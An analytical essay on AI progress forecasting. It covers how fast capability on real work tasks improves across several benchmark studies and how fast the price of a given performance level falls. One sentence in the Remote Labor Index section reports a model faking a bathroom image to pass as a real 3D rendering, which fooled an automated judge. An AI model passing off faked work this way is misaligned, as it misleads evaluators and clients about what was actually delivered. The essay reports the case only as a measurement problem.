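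The feedback loop also weakens as new ideas get harder to find. Suppose computing power is fixed and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles the amount of AI labour. Under the square-root formula, research effort then rises by 41%. If the next doubling needs 30% more effort than the last, it takes 8% less time, and progress accelerates. If it needs 60% more, it takes 13% longer, and progress slows down. Davidson has become more confident that the loop will accelerate, mainly because AI labour seems to have grown quickly for a modest rise in measured capability, but he thinks it could still slow down.

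## Do gains on real work arrive gradually or all at once?

Most users notice progress when a model becomes able to do a particular job, and the evidence is mixed on whether that happens gradually or suddenly. Leading models improved by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on a large sample of ordinary work tasks, whether the tasks were short or long. The best scores on two much harder tests rose from 5% or less to 41% and 98% in little more than a year. The percentage scale helps explain why those rises looked so sudden, but not why they were so much faster than the gains on ordinary tasks.

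### A broad sample of office tasks

*New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), an announcement from the research group MIT FutureTech, contrasts two kinds of progress. In a "crashing wave", models go within a few years from almost never succeeding at some tasks to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve more smoothly across many tasks at once.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradual or sudden gains are more common. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote self-contained examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long. The researchers had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer them in no more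 than 700 words. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 6,648 tasks, half of which take a person more than about 2.75 hours.

The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each first confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as just good enough, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

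A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from its average of 60%. In about half of the job families, length made no clear difference. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models had improved by about the same amount at every task length, and by broadly similar amounts in most job families. Mertens and colleagues therefore conclude that AI capability is improving quickly, but across a broad range of tasks at once.

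When the MIT researchers reanalysed METR's original data, they found that success fell four times as steeply with task length as in their own data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the difference, and errors in the workers' estimates of task length could explain the gap only if those estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.5. The researchers think the most likely reason is that METR's software and research tasks have more definite right answers. In their model, success falls steeply with task length when longer tasks involve longer chains of steps and a single error can ruin the result.

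The survey's format may also have made the curve look flatter than it really is. A 25-hour job that fits into a 150-word brief and a 700-word answer probably leaves out much of the work that makes the job take so long. Raters can also misjudge an answer they have not used, and random errors in yes-or-no verdicts make any trend look weaker. If raters got one verdict in five wrong, a true rise from 20% to 80% would look like a rise from 32% to 68%.

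### How the slope decides the timing

Log-odds make it possible to compare these curves. For a success rate p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 at 50%, −1.39 at 20% and 1.39 at 80%, so a task has to gain 2.77 to go from 20% to 80%. Suppose that doubling a task's length costs a model s in log-odds, and that the length it can handle at a given success rate doubles every d years. The log-odds on a task of fixed length then rise by s/d a year. A steady doubling time can therefore mean a sudden change for each job or a very slow one, depending on s:

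| Tasks | Log-odds lost per doubling of length | Doubling time | Log-odds gained a year | Time from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example with a steep curve | 1 | 4 months | 3 | 11 months |
| METR's, at its recent pace | 0.33 | 4 months | 1 | 2.8 years |
| METR's, at its older pace | 0.33 | 7 months | 0.56 | 5 years |
| MIT's | 0.09 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 6.7 years |

The MIT tasks have the shortest doubling time for task length but the slowest change in success rate. When success barely falls as tasks get longer, a small improvement in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length, so the doubling time is a poor guide to when any job becomes possible. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason. The contrast with METR also looks milder in the table than the terms "waves" and "tides" suggest. At METR's older pace, success on tasks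 of a given length would take five years to rise from 20% to 80%, which few people would call sudden.

A flat curve can hide sudden changes on individual tasks because, as with METR's tasks, averaging can smooth them out. Task length explains less than 1% of the variation in the MIT ratings, by a standard measure of fit, so tasks of the same length must differ greatly in other ways. The slow rise is good evidence against a whole occupation changing at once, at least with models released up to August 2025, but weaker evidence about any single task.

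### Two tests that moved much faster

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made from real freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and web apps. The 240 projects took professionals an average of 29 hours each, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

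The best AI agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the latest rise came from one model. The other two scored only 5 to 5.5 points more than Fable 5 had in June, so a company using either would have seen about a fifth of the rise.

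The test conditions changed over time. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The testers had fixed much of this by the time they ran Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%, so extra time alone did not produce the later gains. For the June results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the run reached its spending limit. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

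Relying on an automated judge could have created a false jump in scores. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its ratings of older models matched those of human judges. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

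The Remote Labor Index also supports the MIT finding about length. Success did not fall as projects got longer, even though these were full projects with files to deliver rather than short written answers. A flat curve of success against length means that short and long jobs improve together, but they can still improve quickly.

The other test, Tier 4 of FrontierMath, originally had 50 research-level math problems, each based on a short research project by a professor or postdoc. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

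These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision on 12 June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of those are public and are not counted in the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. Epoch AI also began giving models ten times as many tokens in November 2025, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

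Epoch AI's checks found no sign that OpenAI's models had an advantage on FrontierMath, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 55% of the hidden problems and 25% of the others.

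### The same scores in log-odds

Converting the record scores to log-odds removes the distortion of the percentage scale:

| Test | Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| | February 2026 | 4.2% | −3.1 |
| | June 2026 | 15.8% | −1.7 |
| | November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | July 2025 | about 5% | −2.9 |
| | October 2025 | 13% | −1.9 |
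| | January 2026 | 31% | −0.8 |
| | May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | June 2026 | 88% | 2.0 |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The three gains on the Remote Labor Index grew sharply in percentage points, at 2, 12 and 26. In log-odds they were 0.5, 1.5 and 1.3, so the last gain was slightly smaller than the second and took a month longer. The first is too small to interpret, since it amounts to 10 projects instead of 6. Progress may have sped up in the spring of 2026, when the test conditions also improved, but the much larger rise in percentage points since June is mostly because scores moved from the flat end of the S-shaped curve towards its steep middle.

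Scores on FrontierMath appear to jump from 48% in May to 88% in June. The 48% comes from a Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which solved 23 of 48 problems with no limit on tokens. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 problems. If no system could get credit for any of those, the Google system solved 23 of at most 31 sound problems, or at least 74%, and much of the apparent jump could come from the revision. But the same adjustment raises the starting score only from 5% to about 8%, so it barely reduces the total gain over the fourteen months.

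The scale cannot explain the difference between these tests and the MIT tasks:

| Tasks | Percentage points a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's, lasting an hour and a half | 9 | 0.41 |
| Remote Labor Index | 37 | 3.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 78 | 5.6 |

The Remote Labor Index rose about four times as fast as success on the MIT tasks in percentage points, and about eight times as fast in log-odds. The gap looks smaller in percentage points because success on the MIT tasks began near 50%, where the same improvement in log-odds adds the most percentage points.

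Timing probably explains some of the gap. The newest model in the MIT study came out in August 2025, and nearly all of the gains on the other two tests came later. The tests also differ in how steeply scores rise with the ECI. In the ECI's formula, the log-odds of a benchmark score rise by the benchmark's slope times the gain in ECI points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the log-odds would rise by 2.9 a year on a benchmark as steep as the ARC-AGI puzzles and by 1.1 on one as shallow as WeirdML. If the Remote Labor Index is about as steep as ARC-AGI, it could have risen almost as fast as it did without any new acceleration at the frontier.

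FrontierMath's yearly gain of 5.6 in log-odds is harder to explain this way, and suggests that models improved unusually fast at this kind of mathematics. The exact figure is fragile because small changes in a score near 0% or 100% change the log-odds a lot. If 39 of the 41 answers had been correct instead of 40, the yearly gain would have been 5.0.

### From a test score to a finished job

People who build tests of this kind need answers they can check. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a Tier 4 contributor, explains that however abstract the question, the answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. A model can therefore find the number without a proof. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

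First Proof (2026) tests AI on research mathematics by asking for complete proofs, which experts grade. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of its 10 problems, but the reviewers found the citations adequate in only 4 of its solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others 0%. Test makers choose problems that current models fail, so a new test often starts with scores near zero, just before they rise fastest. Anyone who follows only the newest tests will therefore see sudden gains more often than they occur in work as a whole.

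The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work, but it too favours results that a judge can inspect. Brand and Burnham note that it consists mostly of multimedia projects, with everything the worker needs supplied at the start. The agent never has to ask clients what they meant or respond when they change their minds. If agents reach high scores, Brand and Burnham expect people to spend less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it, much as happened in programming, but they don't expect the whole job to disappear.

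Adoption can also lag years behind capability. The models in the MIT survey had all the information they needed, but a firm may find that information difficult or expensive to gather, or may face rules against sharing it. Mertens and colleagues add that the cost of fitting a model into a firm's systems could hold back smaller firms in particular. If their trend continues, models will produce acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Calling it an upper bound seems too confident, since their newest model is more than a year old and the best models have kept improving quickly.

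Even a 90% success rate may not save much labour if nobody can tell which answers are wrong, because someone still has to check them all. The last few per cent also take a long time, since going from 80% to 99% requires a gain of 3.2 in log-odds, more than going from 20% to 80%. At the pace of improvement on the Remote Labor Index, a firm that needs 99% reliability would start using AI about a year after one that accepts 80%, compared with almost eight years at the pace of the MIT tasks.

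## How fast does the price of a given level of performance fall?

A firm with a reliable enough model may still have to wait until it costs less than paying a person. How long depends on the constant-quality price, the lowest price for a fixed level of performance. Studies that follow the cheapest model that reaches a given test score mostly find that each year this price falls to between one fifth and one thirteenth of its previous level. Indices that average over the whole market fall more slowly, by about 40% to 70% a year. Prices also fall fastest just after models first reach a score, so no single annual rate suits every forecast.

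### The cheapest model that passes

The usual method is to choose a benchmark and a pass mark, find the cheapest model on sale that reaches it, and repeat this for later dates. Appenzeller (2024) used this method in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and arrived at the rule of thumb that the price falls tenfold a year. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that could score 42% on the MMLU exam, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached the same score for 6 cents per million tokens, a thousandfold fall. For a score of 83%, which required a model as good as GPT-4, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. Appenzeller cautions that developers may have trained some models on the exam's questions, which would inflate their scores.

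In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks, using the scores of well-known models as pass marks, and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. That rate is based on only four models over seven months, during which the lowest price dropped from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI's fitted trend line fell 53-fold in that time, which would be nearly 900-fold if the same pace continued for a full year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

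The choice of exam also matters. Epoch AI's data give these prices per million tokens for the cheapest model that could match GPT-4 on two exams:

| Date | Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | Matching GPT-4 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | $6.00 | $15.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| 23 May 2024 | $0.13 | $2.19 |
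| 13 December 2024 | $0.12 | $2.19 |
| 5 February 2025 | $0.12 | $0.18 |

The price of a given level of performance depends on the test used to define it, because models with the same score may still differ in abilities the test doesn't measure. For about ten weeks in the spring of 2024, matching GPT-4's score on MMLU cost at least 30 times as much as matching its score on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 had scored only 33% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives about 25%, so a much weaker model could equal it there.

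Even on a single benchmark, the estimated rate depends on how researchers calculate it. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, based on a line fitted to the price data. Using only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold a year, because the fitted line starts above the actual price and ends below it.

### Pricing the whole test

A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the same answer costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the cost of running each model on an entire benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens Epoch AI recorded for each model on each test by the model's lowest token price. The prices come from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company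 that compares AI models, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models.

They fitted this formula to each benchmark separately:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + β₂t

Q is the model's score, t is time in years, and cost is the cost of running the benchmark once. The middle term, the log-odds of the score, accounts for better models costing more. If this year's model costs the same as last year's but scores much higher, that counts as a fall in price, because the higher score would have cost more a year ago. For a fixed score, the cost is multiplied by e^(β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold fall per year.

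The main results use only models that were on the price-performance frontier at the time. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less, since a buyer who cared only about score and cost would not choose it. On GPQA Diamond this left 53 of 135 observations. The other two tests were competition mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

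| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the frontier results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The estimate for software is very weak, with only 13 observations and an interval that includes a price increase. Prices fell more slowly across all models, perhaps because developers also compete on speed and on abilities that these tests don't measure. (Over the same period, running the newest and best models became more expensive.)

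The average also combines very different rates of decline. When Gundlach and colleagues split the models into groups by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 1.7-fold a year in the weakest group and 31-fold in the strongest.

They give three reasons, some more convincing than others, for finding slower declines than Epoch AI. One is that they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. According to a passage quoted on the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI had checked this for six of its trends and found that the cost of running the tests fell about as fast as the price per token. The largest difference between the two rates was 200-fold versus 400-fold a year. Reasoning models have become much more common since then, so the correction may matter more now, but it cannot explain the difference between a 900-fold and a 10-fold yearly decline.

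Another reason is that their data begin in April 2024 and so miss the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. This does not explain Epoch AI's most extreme figure, the 900-fold rate, because it comes from May to December 2024, within their period. Their third reason, that they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, seems stronger. A line through four prices can be very steep by chance, or because one cheap model happened to come out soon after an expensive one.

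### New abilities get cheaper fastest

The best measurement that reaches into 2026 is Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. The cost fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. These are costs per question, so they allow for the number of tokens used, but the rates of decline are still slightly above the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

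Roodman and Bye also show that the decline slows with time. The cost of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches it, but 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. In one of their examples, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, close to the average for a newly reached score.

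This pattern helps reconcile the earlier studies. Epoch AI's steepest trends in 2025 started on the day a leading model set the score and lasted only a few months, so they covered the period when prices fall fastest. The strongest group in Gundlach and colleagues' data would also have contained mostly newly reached levels of performance, while models had long since passed the weakest group's scores. Gundlach and colleagues offer a different explanation, which could also be true. They suggest that developers of stronger models make more use of cost-saving techniques such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

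Costs have fallen similarly fast on hard programming tasks. On WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Reasonable ways of fitting the curve give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, equivalent to a 146-fold to 33-fold drop per year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the cost halved every 1 to 2.4 months. Both estimates track each score from when a model first reached it, so they too include the period of fastest decline. They also use prices from 2025 or later for older models, which could distort the trend for any that had become cheaper since their release.

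### Chips, algorithms and competition

A forecaster also needs to know why prices fall, because some causes can run out. If companies are lowering prices by cutting their profit margins, they can do so only until there is no margin left. Better chips and algorithms can keep lowering costs for longer.

To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them should be able to charge much more than it costs to run. The price of open-weight models should therefore fall only as fast as the underlying cost. Dividing that fall by the improvement in chips leaves the part due to algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. If prices fell faster when closed models were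 included, the difference goes down to competition. Applied to their frontier models, the method gives:

| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Stronger competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The estimate for algorithms is very similar on the two tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper, gives the algorithm estimate half the total weight when combining four estimates of AI efficiency, and describes it as close to the rate for pretraining but well below some other measures. The chip estimate is not a major source of uncertainty either. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, compared with the 43% implied by the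 older figure that Gundlach and colleagues used. Using the new figure lowers the contribution of algorithms only from 3.2 to 3.1.

The assumption about open-weight prices is more doubtful. In an earlier post on the same question, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues report that companies charge noticeably different prices for the same open-weight model, and that the model's developer is often among the more expensive providers. Some of the difference reflects speed, since a provider can lower its costs by making customers wait longer. Gundlach and colleagues reduce the problem by using the lowest price on offer.

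The method works as long as the ratio of prices to costs stays the same. If a provider always charges twice its costs, its prices fall at the same rate as its costs. But suppose open-weight providers charged twice their costs at first and only 1.2 times their costs a year and a half later. Shrinking margins would then account for a 1.4-fold fall in price each year, and the contribution of algorithms would drop from 3.2-fold to 2.3-fold.

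Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that part of the fall in price may come from a subsidy, because investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss. A subsidy would exaggerate the trend only if it had grown relative to costs. If it later disappeared, prices would rise even with no change in technology.

The decomposition also depends heavily on excluding poor-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in chips alone, so on this measure algorithms contributed nothing. The best-value models are the better guide to what technology made possible, because many developers of open-weight models were not trying to offer the cheapest possible GPQA score. But the threefold figure applies only to those best-value models, and even for them the 90% interval on GPQA Diamond runs from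 1.5 to 6.8.

The table's competition figure includes everything that made prices fall faster once closed models were included. If closed developers found better algorithms and kept them secret, the method would wrongly count their savings as competition. A cautious forecaster might still use the open-weight rate of about 4.6-fold a year, which assumes that closed developers' profit margins will not shrink further. For competition mathematics, this is well under half the rate for all frontier models.

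Technical progress also has limits. Appenzeller's list of causes includes storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, and developers cannot repeat that saving many times. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that there is probably a minimum size below which models can't be good general-purpose agents, however they are trained. It also says that heavily distilled models tend to be less robust and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the price of a benchmark score has fallen faster than the price of the ability the score is meant to measure.

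### Prices across the whole market

The cheapest model that passes one test may not be the one most people buy. An alternative is a price index for the whole market, like those statistical agencies build for computers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices from 86 providers with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. He estimated how the price per token would have changed in each month from January 2025 to July 2026 if capability had stayed the same.

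The quality-adjusted price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell only 7% a year. Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for about the same price.

The difference between an average and the best deal doesn't fully explain the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell 37% a year for the level that was the median in January 2025, and 57% a year for a level that only the top quarter had reached. Models had already reached both levels when the period began, so the slowing declines that Roodman and Bye found may explain some of the gap. Zhu's prices are also per token, so they leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens. He tried to measure the price per completed task, but he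 had token counts from only one point in time and couldn't tell whether that price had risen or fallen. His data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they don't contradict its 13-fold rate.

An index of this kind also has the problem that Lewis raised about capability scales, which a simple pass mark avoids. Zhu suspected that models had seen the questions of six benchmarks during training, and recalculated the scale without those benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two scales, but the distances between models did change. In one version of the index, this cut the yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%.

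*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a 2026 paper covering February 2024 to October 2026, finds a faster decline of 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. It gives more weight to the models people use most, and holds capability, speed and several other features constant. In a small sample for 2025, Zhu also found that the quality-adjusted price fell faster when he weighted models by use. So the prices buyers paid may have fallen faster than his main index suggests, though not as fast as for a buyer who always switched to the cheapest model that passed.

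### Long pauses and sudden drops

The price of a given level of performance falls in sudden drops, with months of little change between them. In the table of GPT-4-level prices, the lowest price for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 12 in one week, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku. It barely moved from May to December 2024. On MMLU, the lowest price stayed at $15 for six months, fell to $2.19 within ten days in May 2024, and remained there until February 2025.

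May 2024 stands out in other data too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) dates a structural break in token prices to that month. In their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues noticed that prices did not follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale around that time. They suggest that cheap open-weight models may have forced the makers of closed models to charge less for their next releases.

An average over many models falls more smoothly, but it also has steps. In Zhu's index, half of the total decline between January 2025 and July 2026 happened in two months, February and September 2025. Both drops came from new models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and the two smallest versions of GPT-5 in September. The prices of existing models hardly changed in either month.

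The index fell about 56% in the last eleven months of 2025. At that pace, it would have fallen another 40% by July 2026. Instead it rose by about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. A rate measured over a year or two can therefore be badly wrong for the next six months. One flat half-year is not enough to show that the trend has ended, though, since long pauses are normal in a series made of steps.

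### A $1 task, 18 months later

If the price falls F-fold a year, a task that costs $1 today will cost 1 / F^(m/12) dollars after m months. The published rates lead to very different prices after 18 months:

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Price halves every | Price after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' weakest group; Zhu's index | 16 months | 45 cents |
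| 5-fold | Low end of Gundlach and colleagues' main range | 5.2 months | 9 cents |
| 10-fold | High end of that range; Appenzeller's rule | 3.6 months | 3 cents |
| 13-fold | Roodman's average | 3.2 months | 2 cents |
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' strongest group | 2.4 months | 0.6 cents |

The best way to choose between these rates is by how long models have been able to do the task. Suppose a task costs $1 today. If only the newest models can do it, its price might follow Roodman and Bye's pattern, falling at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and slowing steadily to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The task would then cost about 0.7 cents in 18 months. If models first managed it two years ago and its price keeps falling 4.7-fold a year, it would cost about 10 cents in 18 months.

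When the price falls in steps, the price on a particular date is uncertain even if the forecast of the long-run rate is right. Suppose the price falls tenfold a year because a new model appears every six months and cuts it by 68%. After three releases, a task that originally cost $1 costs 3 cents. If the third release comes a few weeks late, the task still costs 10 cents at the end of the 18 months, and if a fourth comes early, it costs only 1 cent. A firm that has to sign a contract on a particular date should therefore plan for at least one fewer price cut than the long-run rate implies.

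All these prices also apply only to a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper model passes. A buyer who kept the same model, and whose provider cut prices by Zhu's average of 7% a year, would still be paying about 90 cents.

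## Why can bills rise while prices fall?

A forecast that AI will get cheaper can refer to the price per token, the constant-quality price, or what users spend on the best available result. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the constant-quality price falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Spending on the best result also depends on how many tokens the newest models use, so it can rise while both prices fall.

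### From a token price to a bill

What a user pays to get a task done is roughly

cost per task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If a model succeeds half the time, the buyer pays for an average of two attempts per finished task. In practice, bills have separate prices for input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes, including its reasoning).

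Suppose token prices fall fivefold in a year, while the best model comes to use ten times as many tokens:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Cost of one attempt | Success rate | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 40% | $2.50 |
| This year's best | $2 | 1,000,000 | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 |
| This year's best, set to reason briefly | $2 | 100,000 | $0.20 | 40% | $0.50 |

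The bill for the same number of attempts doubles, but in this example the success rate also doubles, so a finished task costs the same as before. A buyer content with last year's performance pays a fifth as much. Token prices fall by the same amount in all three rows.

The formula is exact if every attempt has the same chance of success, the buyer retries until one works, and spotting a failure costs nothing. Retrying helps much less when a model always fails at certain tasks, which METR's data suggest is common. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and the model always completes 50 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 50. The formula gives $2 per finished task. A buyer who gives up on a task after three failed attempts spends $50 on the tasks that succeed and $150 on those that fail, which comes to $4 per finished task, and still has 50 tasks left to do.

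Checking a model's work can cost more than the tokens. This year's best model uses $2 of tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. If a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt, at $60 an hour, each finished task costs ($2 + $10) / 0.8, or $15. Cutting the token price by another four fifths would lower that to only $13, while raising the success rate to 95% at the old token price would lower it to about $12.60. A firm in this position can sensibly choose a more expensive model that succeeds more often, even though its AI bill rises.

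### What it costs to run a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in test costs between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best-scoring model of the day rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Across all models, the cost of running the GPQA Diamond science exam rose, while the average cost of running the SWE-bench Verified software test stayed roughly flat. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified. In an extreme case they cite from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

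The 3-fold to 18-fold range is a weak basis for a forecast because Gundlach and colleagues' frontier samples contain only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which sharply raised token use, and an increase of that size may not happen again.

They also estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending. Among the best-value models, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when they held the cost of running the test fixed. In competition mathematics, holding the cost fixed reduced the annual rise only from 2.6 to 2.2. A buyer with a fixed budget would therefore have seen about half the measured progress on GPQA Diamond and most of it in mathematics.

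### Flagship prices in 2025 and 2026

The list prices of the most capable models did not fall steadily over these two years. OpenAI's and Google's rose, while Anthropic's fell and then partly recovered. These are the standard prices in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second:

| Developer | 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 1.25 / 10 | GPT-5.5: 5 / 30 | GPT-6 Astra: 10 / 50 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 8 / 40 |
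| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 15 / 75 | Claude Opus 4.7: 5 / 25 | Claude Fable 5.1: 10 / 50 | Claude Fable 5.2: 8 / 40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1.25 / 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2 / 12 | Gemini 4 Argon: 2 / 10 | Gemini 4 Argon: 4 / 20 |

The GPT-6 Astra price comes from OpenAI's price page, and the Claude prices for 2025 and October 2026 come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic gives the Fable 5.2 price in its description of the model. The May prices come from *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026). The rest come from sites that track prices: UsagePricing for GPT-5, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) for its successor, MetaCTO's *Introduction to Google Gemini* for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) for Gemini 4 Argon.

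OpenAI's top output price rose fivefold from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but much of that rise comes from a new, more expensive tier. GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, costs $2 for input and $10 for output, the same output price as GPT-5. Anthropic likewise put Fable above Opus, whose price has fallen from $15 for input and $75 for output to $4 and $20. Google's December increase is the end of an introductory discount. Forecasters who track the price of a company's flagship are therefore comparing different products over time.

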